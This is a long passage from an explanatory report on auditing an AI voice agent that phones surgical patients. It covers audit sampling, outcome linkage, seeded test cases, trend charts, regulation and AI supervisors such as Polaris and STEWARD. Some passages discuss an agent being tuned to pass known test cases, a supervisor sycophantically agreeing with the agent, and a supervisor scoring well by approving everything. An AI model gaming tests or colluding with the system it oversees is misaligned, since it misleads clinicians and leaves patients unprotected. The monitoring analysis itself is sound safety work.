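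Reconciliation takes little staff time unless it finds patients who were missed. If 2% of the invented clinic's patients have no completed call, a nurse has to phone 200 people a year. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, compared with 117 hours for listening to a tenth of the closed calls. The actual time would be somewhat higher, because people who didn't answer the agent may not answer the nurse's first call.

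### A 98% completion rate

Suppose that the invented clinic's 10,000 patients come from three branches, and that this time some of them don't answer. A fourth branch, Harbour, opens and performs surgery on 1,000 patients a year, but nobody adds it to the search that builds the agent's call list.

| Branch | Patients due, from theatre logs | On the agent's list | Completed calls | Rate in the agent's report | Rate after reconciliation |
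|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,410 | 98% | 98% |
| North | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 | 98% | 98% |
| South | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,450 | 98% | 98% |
| Harbour | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Not listed | 0% |
| Total | 11,000 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% | 89% |

The agent's report is correct about the patients it covers. It divides 9,800 completed calls by the 10,000 patients on the agent's list, and Harbour's patients are in neither number.

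If 3% of patients need a clinician, Harbour has 30 of them, twice as many as the agent misses through errors of judgement. The 200 patients whom the report does show as incomplete include only about six who need one. Raising the completion rate from 98% to 99% would reach perhaps three more patients who need help, while Harbour's 30 would still get no call.

The nurses might not notice that they never get an escalation from Harbour, although at its usual rate the agent would send about 125 a year (two or three a week) from a branch of that size.

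Reconciliation would expose the gap on Harbour's first day of surgery, provided that the theatre log includes Harbour's operations. If the new branch keeps its own log and nobody has connected it, the independent list omits the same patients as the agent's. The clinic can guard against this by occasionally checking the list against records unrelated to follow-up, such as its bills for surgery or the surgeons' rota.

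### Volume alarms and artificial patients

Alarms for unusually low volume can catch a sudden breakdown before the next reconciliation. The invented clinic's agent makes about 40 calls and five escalations per working day. If each call has a 12.6% chance of ending in an escalation, a day without any would happen by chance about once a year, so false alarms would be rare. The clinic should count the escalations that arrive in the nurses' inbox, because the agent's log would look normal even if messages were getting lost on the way.

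Small branches are harder to monitor this way. A branch with four calls a day has no escalations on more than half of its days, so it would take about ten working days without one to justify the same alarm. Watching the clinic's total would not solve this, because if such a branch dropped out, the daily total would fall from 40 calls to 36, which looks like a slightly quiet day. An alarm that compares this week with last week cannot detect the problem at Harbour, because Harbour's volume has always been zero.

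Staff can test the whole path with a seeded test case that starts in the hospital's records rather than at the start of a call. They create a record for a fictional patient who had a hernia repair a week ago, with a phone number that a colleague or a computer answers. Whichever answers reports a fever and a weeping wound. The agent should call on the right day and escalate the case, and a nurse should find the message and record what she did. If no nurse has recorded a response by the deadline, someone traces how far the case got.

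If staff typed the artificial patient straight into the agent's call list, the test would skip the step that failed at Harbour. Staff also have to keep the artificial patient out of the bills, the real appointment slots and the completion rate. The nurse should learn that the patient is not real when she opens the message, so that she loses a minute rather than half an hour. One such patient a day still increases the invented clinic's escalations by a fifth, so a clinic may prefer to have some artificial patients report no symptoms. Those patients would test the list and the phone line but not the inbox.

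Each artificial patient tests only one route. In Spokane, an order could arrive or be lost depending on which location the doctor chose, so a daily test order to a location that worked would have passed every time. A clinic with four branches, three languages and five kinds of operation has 60 combinations. With one artificial patient per working day, it would test each combination about once every 12 weeks, so it should begin with new branches and anything the vendor has just changed.

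Artificial patients also have working phone numbers, so a clinic that uses them can't detect this way that a real patient's number is out of date, and it still needs reconciliation.

### Completion rates by patient group

A high overall completion rate can hide a low rate for one group of patients, just as it can for one branch. Suppose 300 of the invented clinic's original 10,000 patients speak little English, and the agent completes calls with only half of them. If it completes calls with all but 50 of the other 9,700, its overall rate is still 98%.

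The clinic should therefore calculate completion rates separately by language, age and access to a phone. The 300 patients in this example amount to about 25 a month. A clinic that expects 24 or 25 completed calls and sees 12 or 13 has good reason to investigate after one month. For much smaller groups, a percentage means little, but a nurse can read the names of the patients the agent didn't reach.

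Software often can't put a patient without a phone number on a call list. If the clinic calculates its rate from that list, it leaves out the patients who are hardest to reach, and the rate goes up. When patients share a phone with a relative or have given a daughter's number, the agent may fail to confirm who is speaking. Patients with no language or phone number on record should have their own row in the table, since whoever left those fields blank may have left out other details too.

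The split also helps the clinic decide what to do about the gaps. If patients over 80 often hang up during the identity check, the vendor may be able to slow or shorten the greeting. But if Emma's difficulties with Yorkshire accents are any guide, some patients will stay hard for a voice agent to understand, and a third automated call will probably go no better than the first two. A nurse should phone those patients, with an interpreter if they need one.

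## Auditing the calls that no clinician reviews

Reconciliation can't find the invented clinic's 15 missed escalations, because each of those patients has a completed call on record. The agent wrongly decided not to escalate them. To find such errors, a clinic can listen to a sample of closed calls or check which patients later went to hospital. It can also test the agent and its reviewers with cases it already knows the right answer to, or watch for changes in how often the agent escalates.

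### Listening to a random sample

The invented clinic's agent closes 8,745 calls a year. Suppose nurses listen to a random 5% of them, about 437 recordings. At eight minutes each, that takes 58 hours.

Each missed escalation has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 15 is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. But a nurse may hear a missed escalation without recognising it. If auditors recognise 60% of the misses they hear, their chance of finding any particular one falls to 3%, and their chance of finding at least one in a year falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or 37%.

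The auditors will therefore probably find no misses in their first year, which would be weak evidence in the agent's favour. By the rule of three, a sample of 437 calls without a miss is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 0.7%, or 60 patients a year, even if the auditors recognise every miss.

A random audit also does little for the missed patients themselves, since it leaves out 19 in 20 of them. It is meant to estimate how often the agent misses someone, and it is the only one of the four methods that samples ordinary patients whether or not they later came to harm. If nurses listen every week, they hear each sampled call within days, so a missed patient they find may still benefit.

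Auditors should write down their own decision before they see the agent's, as the clinicians in the Dora studies did. It also helps to mix in some escalated calls, so that "no concerns" isn't the right answer nearly every time. To catch problems that the agent never asked about, a nurse could phone 100 of the 437 patients within a day or two of the agent's call, which would take about 17 more hours.

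### Listening to riskier calls more often

A clinic that knows which kinds of calls its agent handles badly can find more misses in the same time. In the earlier example, ten of the 15 missed patients had heart failure, although only 1,720 of the 8,745 closed calls were to heart failure patients. Suppose the auditors listen to a fifth of those calls (344) and only 93 of the other 7,025, which still totals 437. The chance that the sample includes none of the misses is now 0.8¹⁰ × 0.987⁵, or about 10%.

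| Closed calls audited | Hours a year | Chance that the sample includes a miss | Chance that auditors recognise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at random | 58 | 54% | 37% |
| 10% at random | 117 | 79% | 60% |
| 20% at random | 233 | 96% | 85% |
| 5%, mostly heart failure | 58 | 90% | 73% |

Choosing the calls well helps more here than reviewing twice as many, but only if the clinic is right about which patients are at higher risk. If all 15 misses were among the other patients, the last sample would have only an 18% chance of including one.

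Auditors might also listen more often to calls in which a patient changed an answer after the agent repeated the question, as happened with the floaters in Maastricht, or in which a relative did the talking. The agent's confidence score is less useful than it seems, because it can't identify errors that the agent made confidently. For the same reason, every closed call should have some chance of selection.

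When a sample favours one group, the clinic has to weight the results. Suppose the auditors find two misses among the 344 heart failure calls and none among the other 93. Applying the rate of two in 437 to all 8,745 closed calls would give 40 misses, a large overestimate, because the auditors sampled most heavily from the group where misses were more common. Each heart failure call in the sample represents five (1,720 ÷ 344), and each of the others represents about 76 (7,025 ÷ 93). The weighted estimate is 2 × 5 + 0 × 76, or ten misses.

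The estimate of ten is reasonably close to the true number in this example, 15, but a single miss among the 93 other calls would have raised it to 86. Finding two misses in a fifth of the heart failure calls is also compatible with as many as 33 in that whole group. A clinic should report such an estimate with its range, and combine several years of data if the software hasn't changed much.

### Tracing hospital visits back to the call

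*Outcome linkage* works backwards from patients who came to harm. A program matches emergency visits, readmissions, deaths and complaints against the list of closed calls, and a clinician reviews each match.

Suppose that 350 of the invented clinic's patients visit its own hospital's emergency department within 30 days of a closed call, for any reason. Six of the 15 missed patients are among them. Three more go to other hospitals, and the remaining six see a family doctor or get better by themselves. About one in 58 of the 350 patients therefore had a missed escalation, compared with one in 583 closed calls overall. A nurse who spends five minutes on each patient's record needs 29 hours, plus another eight to listen to the 60 calls that look relevant. In those 37 hours she could find up to six missed patients, while a random audit would include fewer than one a year on average.

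She learns about them late, however, because a 30-day window means waiting at least a month after the call, and by then the harm has usually happened. If a software update had reduced the agent's sensitivity from 95% to 85%, the agent would be missing nearly four patients a month in the meantime. The earliest sign is often a patient who rings the clinic back a few days after the agent closed her call. The switchboard can log those calls at almost no cost, and someone should read the log weekly.

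Patients treated elsewhere are harder to trace. Some regions share hospital records, and insurers can see visits to any hospital, but insurers' claims data may take months to arrive. A clinic with access to neither source can ask a random sample of patients a month after the call whether they have needed a doctor. It should also check death records, since a patient who dies at home has no hospital visit to match.

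Most of the 350 visits have nothing to do with the call, such as when a man breaks his wrist on the ice. Others are less clear. A patient may have been well on the day of the call and developed a blood clot five days later, or may have had a complication without symptoms, as several patients in the Dora studies did. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the problem was present when the agent called, whether a nurse would have discovered it by phone, and whether earlier treatment would have helped. An error still counts if earlier treatment wouldn't have helped, because the same error could matter for the next patient.

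Knowing the outcome makes this judgement harder. "A bit tired" sounds ominous once the listener knows the patient collapsed the next day. The clinic can reduce this bias by mixing the recordings with calls to similar patients who stayed well and withholding the outcomes until the nurse has decided.

Missed escalations won't show up in the total number of emergency visits, which some managers will prefer to watch because it takes almost no work. If the agent missed twice as many patients, that would add at most 15 visits to the 350, and chance alone typically changes such a total by nearly 20 from one year to the next.

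### Cases with a known answer

Airport security has a similar problem, since screeners look at thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many X-ray machines can insert a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, a practice known as *threat image projection*. The software then displays a message that the threat was artificial if the screener flagged the bag, or that she missed one if she let it through. Her employer learns how often she detects weapons, and she sees them far more often than she would in real luggage alone, which may also counteract the low-prevalence effect.

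A follow-up clinic can test the agent with seeded cases in the same way. It could write 60 cases of patients who clearly need a clinician and have staff or their relatives phone the agent as those patients. An agent with a sensitivity of 95% would miss three on average. If an update reduced its sensitivity to 85%, it would miss nine on average. A clinic that investigates whenever the agent misses seven or more would detect this drop 82% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 3% of rounds if sensitivity were still 95%. Sixty calls take eight hours, so the clinic could have its answer within a day of the update. After the same drop, the 5% random audit would include about two misses a year instead of one, which is too small a difference to tell the clinic much.

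The mix of cases doesn't match that of real patients, so the result is useful mainly for comparison with the last round. If the vendor sees the cases, it may tune the agent to pass them, so the clinic should keep them private and rewrite some each round. An agent based on a language model may respond differently to the same words on different days, so it helps to repeat a few cases within a round.

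The other use is to test the auditors. The 60% recognition rate in the example above was an assumption, and a real clinic can't know its rate without planting recordings that contain a missed escalation. Two planted recordings a month add about three hours of listening a year. If the auditors recognise 14 of the 24, their estimated recognition rate is 58%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 78%. The clinic can correct its estimate of missed escalations by dividing it by 0.58. The planted cases need an undisputed right answer, which tends to make them easier than real ones, so the auditors' recognition rate on real calls is probably lower.

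Marcus Schabacker, who leads the American patient safety organisation ECRI, has argued for such checks. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker gave the example of a clinician who must look at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. The hospital can't learn from this requirement alone how often the clinician catches a serious error, so it has to audit the review as well.

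Nurses may object that planted cases are deceptive, especially if they already feel watched at work. That objection would be fair if the clinic kept the whole practice secret. The clinic can instead tell everyone that the queue contains test cases, without saying which, and reveal each one as soon as the nurse has decided. It should report results for the team and keep them out of individual appraisals. Airport screeners are tested in much the same way, although their employers do use the results to judge them.

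Added workload is a stronger objection when test cases go into a live queue, because a nurse who spends ten minutes on an invented patient with chest pain keeps a real patient waiting. Planting recordings in the audit queue avoids this, since no patient is waiting for the result. Staff who expect tests may also mistake a real emergency for one, so they have to treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

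### Watching the escalation rate

Charting how often the agent escalates takes minutes a week, because the software already records it. The hypothetical clinic's agent escalates about 24 patients a week, but the count can vary between about 15 and 33 by chance alone. A clinic that waits for a week outside this range before investigating would miss a small but lasting drop.

A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up small differences until they become hard to dismiss. To detect a fall, the clinic starts at zero and each week adds 22 minus the number of escalations. The 22 is the expected 24 less an allowance of two for ordinary variation. If the running total drops below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. If it exceeds 20, someone investigates. Suppose the vendor updates the agent at the end of week 2:

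| Week | Escalations | 22 minus escalations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 16 | 6 | 17 |
| 8 | 18 | 4 | 21 |

None of these weeks is unusual by itself, but the chart raises an alarm in week 8. With these settings, it would take about seven weeks on average to detect a fall from 24 to 19 a week, and it would raise a false alarm roughly once every six years. A limit below 20 would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. A second running total, for increases, would show whether the agent had started to send nurses too many healthy patients.

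The clinic can't tell from an alarm alone whether the agent has got worse, since the agent may only be making fewer unnecessary escalations. To find out, the clinic would have to run its test cases and listen to recent closed calls.

A flat chart is even less informative. Suppose an update makes the agent miss 30 patients a year instead of 15, and also makes it escalate 15 more healthy ones. It still escalates 1,255 patients, so the rate doesn't change. Without the extra false escalations, the total would fall by 15 a year, or about one every three and a half weeks, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance on a chart of the total.

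A change in the patient mix can have the same result even if the agent isn't updated. If the share of the invented clinic's calls that go to people with heart failure rose from 20% to 40%, and the agent performed as before within each group, its escalation rate would rise only from 12.6% to 12.9%, while its missed escalations would rise from 15 to about 24.

Separate charts for each reason and patient group can reveal some of these changes. Suppose four of the 24 weekly escalations are for breathlessness. If an update makes the agent worse at recognising breathlessness and quicker to escalate wound concerns, the total may stay at 24 while the breathlessness count drops to one. The clinic can also chart how often the agent repeats a question or fails to classify an answer, because trouble with speech recognition may appear there first. But each additional chart adds false alarms, so a clinic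 with thirty charts will be investigating something most months.

### Dividing the hours

The four methods find different failures, so a clinic can't simply choose the cheapest.

| Method | What it can find | How soon | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 5% of closed calls | Misses that a listener can hear | Days | 58 |
| Outcome linkage | Misses followed by a hospital visit, death or complaint | One to several months | 37 |
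| Seeded test cases, four rounds for the agent and two a month for auditors | Failures that the clinic thought to test | The same day | 35 |
| Trend charts | Changes in the agent's behaviour | Weeks | 13 |

The 143 hours are about a tenth of the 1,458 hours that the agent saves the invented clinic's nurses. They don't include the time to write the cases and connect the records, which could easily exceed 143 hours in the first year. A clinic that doesn't have time for all four should probably start with outcome linkage and a round of test cases after every update, since those find the most problems per hour. But it would then have no good estimate of how many patients the agent misses, and no way to notice a kind of miss that nobody had imagined and that rarely sends anyone to hospital.

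Larger organisations have an advantage because they can pool audits from many clinics. If 100 clinics like this one each audited 5% of their closed calls and pooled the results, their samples would include about 75 missed escalations a year, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about a quarter of its true value. A vendor is well placed to pool the results, but it could still overlook a local failure, such as the agent being unable to follow the accent of one clinic's patients, because that clinic would contribute only a few of the missed escalations.

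### What regulators and accreditors ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a coalition of hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to check AI tools more often the closer the tools are to decisions about patients, and to compare their outputs with known parameters, which could include seeded test cases. It also advises them to settle in the contract who does the monitoring, and to arrange for vendors to tell them about updates that call for an unplanned check.

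This advice is sensible but gives no numbers. The invented clinic could follow it by listening to 20 closed calls a year, yet have only a 3% chance of hearing any of its 15 misses. The guidance covers everything from diagnosis to billing, so it could hardly set a sample size, and each hospital has to work out its own.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification based on this work, a week after CHAI published playbooks on AI governance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification covers five areas, including monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme is voluntary and does not certify individual products. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for finding an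 agent's errors, but not how many errors the agent makes. Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, was the first network to earn one, according to its *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI in* (2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI that counts as a medical device, is still gathering information on how to monitor these devices in use. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) observes that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device behaves once patients, staff and guidelines change. The agency asked hospitals and companies what prompts them to look more closely at a device and how they divide the work between human experts and automated monitoring.

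A second paper, the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, followed in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three kinds of monitoring under consideration: periodic retesting, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and monitoring for gradual decline in performance. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the retesting would use thresholds set in advance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA also recognises that escalating too little or too much can be unsafe, and asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

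The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this, because no test before launch can include every kind of patient. For follow-up agents, however, the value of that monitoring depends heavily on how many calls are audited. One clinic's 5% audit would often find nothing in a year, even if its agent missed several times as many patients as expected. Reviewing pooled samples from many clinics and linking calls to patients' later outcomes would be a much better substitute for evidence before launch.

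Neither paper is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the August paper is for discussion only and proposes no policy change. Comments closed on 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups are asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is largely true for software faults and pooled miss rates, but a vendor usually can't see that a patient went to an emergency department three weeks after a call, so hospitals would still have to supply the outcomes.

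### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The best figures are for *predictive AI*, software that gives each patient a risk score. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 79% of those using predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 58.1% for the same year, apparently because it counts only hospitals that evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

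Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of hospitals responded, and those that monitor their AI may have been more likely to respond. The percentages also don't show what the monitoring consisted of, and a hospital that glances at a vendor's dashboard once a year might reasonably have answered yes.

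Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee and the heads of departments. Sharing responsibility can help, but each group may assume that another is listening to the recordings.

No comparable national figure seems to exist for follow-up agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that generative AI was already more common than predictive AI in the 2025 round of the survey, so the 79% may describe a shrinking part of the AI that hospitals use. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarises a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, which found significant gaps in how their organisations validate AI and measure its success.

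Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the more developed programmes. Hujber reports in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that its evaluation team tests tools on local patients' data before approving them and keeps monitoring them afterwards. One of Duke's tools writes a note at discharge about problems such as housing or transport. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* states that the tool produced notes for 13,491 hospital stays, and that the average quality scores clinicians gave the notes over six months were above 4.75 out of five in every category. These scores are good evidence that the notes are usually accurate and readable, but rare failures would barely change them, as with the average scores for Healink's replies.

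ECRI is recruiting hospitals to help develop a method for tracking AI devices in use, under a contract with the FDA that Schabacker announced in November 2026. He gave no timetable.

### After a confirmed miss

Suppose an auditor at the hypothetical clinic listens to a nine-day-old call in which a man on blood thinners says his stools have gone "black as tar", which can mean bleeding in the gut. The agent recorded no bleeding and closed the call. A clinician should phone him at once, before anyone discusses whose fault it was, and tell him that the clinic should have rung earlier. If he doesn't answer, she should try his relatives or his family doctor. Meanwhile, someone should save the recording, the transcript and the software's version number, because the vendor may overwrite them.

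He is unlikely to be the only patient the agent missed. Each miss found in a 5% random sample represents about 20 among the year's closed calls, and more if auditors overlook some. Those 20 won't all have the same cause, so the clinic needs to establish what went wrong in this call. The speech recogniser may have misheard him, or the agent may have failed to connect black stools with bleeding despite a correct transcript.

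If the transcript is correct, staff can search the others. Suppose 900 of the year's closed calls went to people on blood thinners, and 30 of their transcripts mention dark or black stools. Listening to those 30 calls takes four hours. The nurse should begin with the most recent, since those patients are the most likely to still be bleeding and untreated. A word search will miss patients who described the symptom differently or whom the software misheard, so she should also listen to a random 100 of the remaining 870 calls. If she finds nothing in those, there could still be about 26 more such patients. Listening to all 870 would take 116 hours. A clinic might well accept that for a possible haemorrhage but not for a mild rash.

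Meanwhile, a nurse should listen to every closed call with a patient on blood thinners the same day. At about 17 calls a week, this takes a little over two hours. If the cause is unknown, or could affect any patient, the clinic has to go back to reviewing every call or suspend the agent.

Someone needs the authority to suspend the agent on a Friday evening. Health Data Management separates the power to override the system in a single case from the powers to suspend it for a whole unit and to decide when it is safe to use again. The nurse on duty should have the first power. The other two could belong to a named doctor and a deputy, neither of whom is responsible for achieving the savings expected from the agent.

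The clinic should also report the miss externally, since other clinics probably use the same software. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI errors like any other patient safety event and to share the details, without names, through an independent organisation. ECRI's reporting network now accepts reports of errors and near misses involving clinical AI, according to HIT Consultant. Reporting only to the vendor may get the fault corrected, but the vendor has little incentive to tell its other customers how many patients they should call back.

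When the vendor supplies a correction, the clinic can test it with variations of the man's call that describe black stools in different words and accents. If the agent catches every case, the nurse can stop listening to every call with a patient on blood thinners. The auditors should still sample those calls more heavily than the rest, because an agent that misses one in twenty patients with this complaint could get through sixty test cases without a miss.

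## Using a second AI system to supervise the first

A *supervisory agent* is a second AI system that checks the follow-up agent's outputs and can stop them or send them to a clinician. At the hypothetical clinic, a nurse who audits 5% of closed calls doesn't hear about 8,300 of them, but a supervisory agent could check them all.

The supervisor works from what the patient said, the patient's record and the follow-up agent's proposed action. For the man whose stools were "black as tar", the agent proposed closing the call. A supervisor would find the blood thinner in his record, connect it with the black stools, and estimate how seriously he might be harmed and how likely the agent was to be wrong. If both estimates were low, it would let the call close. If it was unsure, or the possible harm was serious, it would send the call to a nurse. When an agent proposes something more active, such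 as renewing a prescription, the supervisor can also block it until a clinician decides.

The supervisor has to weigh the risk of doing nothing as well as the risk of acting. A supervisor that only screened the agent's words for bad advice would pass this call, because the agent gave none.

### Polaris and its supervisor models

Mukherjee and colleagues describe Hippocratic AI's Polaris as one conversational model supervised by more than thirty others, each with a narrow job such as spotting an overdose, checking the caller's identity or deciding whether to escalate. Some supervisors guide the conversational model while it talks, while slower ones make the system pause before a sensitive action. After the call, another model checks the forms against the whole transcript.

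The company compared error rates with and without these additional models:

| Task | Conversational model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Lab results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The rates in the top three rows come from Hippocratic AI's own retrospective audits of live patient calls, and the table doesn't give the number of calls. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which presumably never spoke to these patients, so the company probably replayed recorded conversations to each system. A replay is a fair way to compare decisions about the same words, but it can't show what a patient would have said if the system had asked a different question.

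Most of the fall in escalation errors from 7.4% to 0.07% may be a reduction in false alarms rather than missed escalations. The full system escalated 0.77% of connected calls in August 2025. If the error rates also refer to all connected calls, and the audited calls were similar to those in August, then at most 0.84% of patients needed escalation (0.77% plus 0.07%). The conversational model alone can't have missed more patients than that, so at least 6.5 of its 7.4 percentage points were probably unnecessary escalations. This fits the company's explanation that the specialist models reduce over-escalation by asking follow-up questions.

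On the same assumptions, the full system missed about one in 12 of the patients who needed a human if all the remaining errors were missed escalations, and none if they were all false escalations. Hippocratic AI classified all of these errors as harmless, which is some reassurance, but a clinic considering the product should ask for separate figures for missed and false escalations.

The booking result is easier to interpret because a checking model can query the appointment system during the call to see whether the booking exists, instead of relying on the conversation. It has no similar source for checking whether a patient is short of breath, and usually has only the patient's words.

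### ADVOCATE and the end of routine approval

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), an American government agency, is funding an AI supervisor meant to work with agents from different companies and for any disease, as part of a programme that starts with heart failure. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out a 39-month plan for an agent that talks to patients between visits and changes their prescriptions, and for a supervisor that checks each decision. ARPA-H says the supervisor is meant to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians review and approve a model's output before it affects care.

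The case for dropping routine approval rests on a shortage of clinicians. Doctors treat heart failure with four classes of medicine and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure and kidney function at each step. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients took target doses of at least three of the four, Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist. If a doctor had to approve every dose change, the agent would still depend on clinicians who are in short supply.

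The risk is also higher than in a follow-up call, since a wrong dose can damage a patient's kidneys or disturb the heart's rhythm. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns.

ARPA-H requires developers to train the supervisor independently of the agent, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", presumably meaning a supervisor's tendency to agree with the agent. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an organisation could bid to build both, but only with separate, technically independent proposals. In *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, a consultancy's guide for bidders, Apadula reports that an amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration for both systems. A supervisor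 that refers many cases to clinicians is less automated, so bidders had a reason to promise few referrals.

The supervisor should judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 85% of the time by the end of the first year and more than 95% by the end of the second. For judging how urgently a patient needs care and how risky an intervention is, the targets are 90% and then 97%. The supervisor should respond within three seconds at first and later within one.

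These targets don't distinguish sensitivity from specificity. A supervisor that approved every closed call at the invented clinic would be right 99.8% of the time and catch none of the 15 misses. The same strategy could score well with the heart failure agent. ARPA-H's target is a serious error rate below 3% by the end of the second year, and if the agent had a 3% rate and made no other mistakes, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. The outside evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, can avoid this problem by reporting how many of the agent's errors the supervisor catches and how many sound decisions it flags.

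### Stanford's supervisor and the planned trials

In September 2026 ARPA-H chose three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, to build heart failure agents, and Stanford University to build STEWARD, the AI system that will supervise them. The programme's total budget is $62.7 million. Stanford's share is $14.9 million, according to *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026).

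STEWARD has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first looks for outliers by comparing the patient and the recommendation with clinical trial data, or with guidelines and past decisions where no trial data exist. The second applies rules to the patient's history, the dose and possible drug interactions. In the third, an auditing agent researches the case and writes a reason for its verdict on each claim. If only cases that look suspicious reach the auditing agent, this order will save a lot of computing, but errors that look ordinary may never get that far, and most missed escalations at a follow-up clinic would look ordinary.

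Euan Ashley, who co-leads the project, told Vuong that several doses may be correct for a patient, so the team concentrates on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. His colleague Akshay Chaudhari compared the work to being a critic, which is usually easier than being the artist. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, expects the supervisor to be the harder system to build. Both views may be right, because a dangerous dose appears in the agent's recommendation, but STEWARD must also detect questions that the agent failed to ask, in any disease.

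Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials. Duke leads a group of five health systems with large rural populations. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years, and plans to use the agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. It will run them in randomised trials and in *shadow mode*, in which the software makes decisions that nobody acts on.

ARPA-H plans to randomise patients to the AI or to usual care. That comparison can show whether the agent and supervisor together help patients, but not how much the supervisor contributes, because no group gets the agent alone. Leaving out such a group is understandable when the agent can change heart medicines. Shadow mode could provide some evidence of the supervisor's contribution if clinicians also examine decisions that the supervisor approved.

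No clinical results exist yet. Vuong describes STEWARD as in its early stages, with clinical studies still to come. Manesh Patel, the technical lead at Duke, says AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof" (Duke University School of Medicine, *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*). *Clinical AI agents*, a review by Ardic (2026), also found that the evidence on such agents is largely technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks.

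### A 95% supervisor at the invented clinic

Suppose the invented clinic buys a supervisor that meets the 95% target in the most useful sense, flagging 95% of missed escalations and only 5% of soundly closed calls. It flags about 14 of the 15 misses, but also 437 of the 8,730 sound calls. Nurses therefore get about 451 flags a year, of which 3% are missed escalations. The table shows how this changes if the supervisor is better or worse, assuming a nurse spends ten minutes on the phone with every flagged patient.

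| Supervisor is right on | Misses flagged, of 15 | Sound calls flagged | Share of flags that are real | Nurse hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of each kind | 12.8 | 1,310 | 1% | 220 |
| 95% of each kind | 14.3 | 437 | 3% | 75 |
| 97% of each kind | 14.6 | 262 | 5% | 46 |
| 99% of each kind | 14.9 | 87 | 15% | 17 |

Going from 85% to 99% finds only two more missed patients a year but saves about 200 hours of phoning. A clinic choosing between two supervisors should therefore compare how often each one flags a sound call.

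Most of the flags are false because the agent rarely makes a serious error. If an agent made a serious error in 3% of 10,000 decisions, the same 95% accurate supervisor would flag 285 real errors and 485 sound decisions, so 37% of its flags would be correct. If a vendor improves the agent without changing the supervisor, a smaller share of the flags will be correct, and staff may conclude that the supervisor has got worse.

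The invented clinic might also catch fewer than 14 misses. If its agent already has built-in supervisor models, as Polaris does, the 15 misses are the ones those models failed to catch. They are probably harder to detect than the errors a developer would use to test a new supervisor.

Even so, the 451 flagged calls contain far more misses than a random sample of similar size would. A random 5% audit covers nearly as many calls (437) but includes fewer than one miss a year on average. Nurses can listen to all 451 recordings in 60 hours or phone the patients in 75, and a clinic that has saved 1,458 hours has time for either.

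### Alerts that are right 3% of the time

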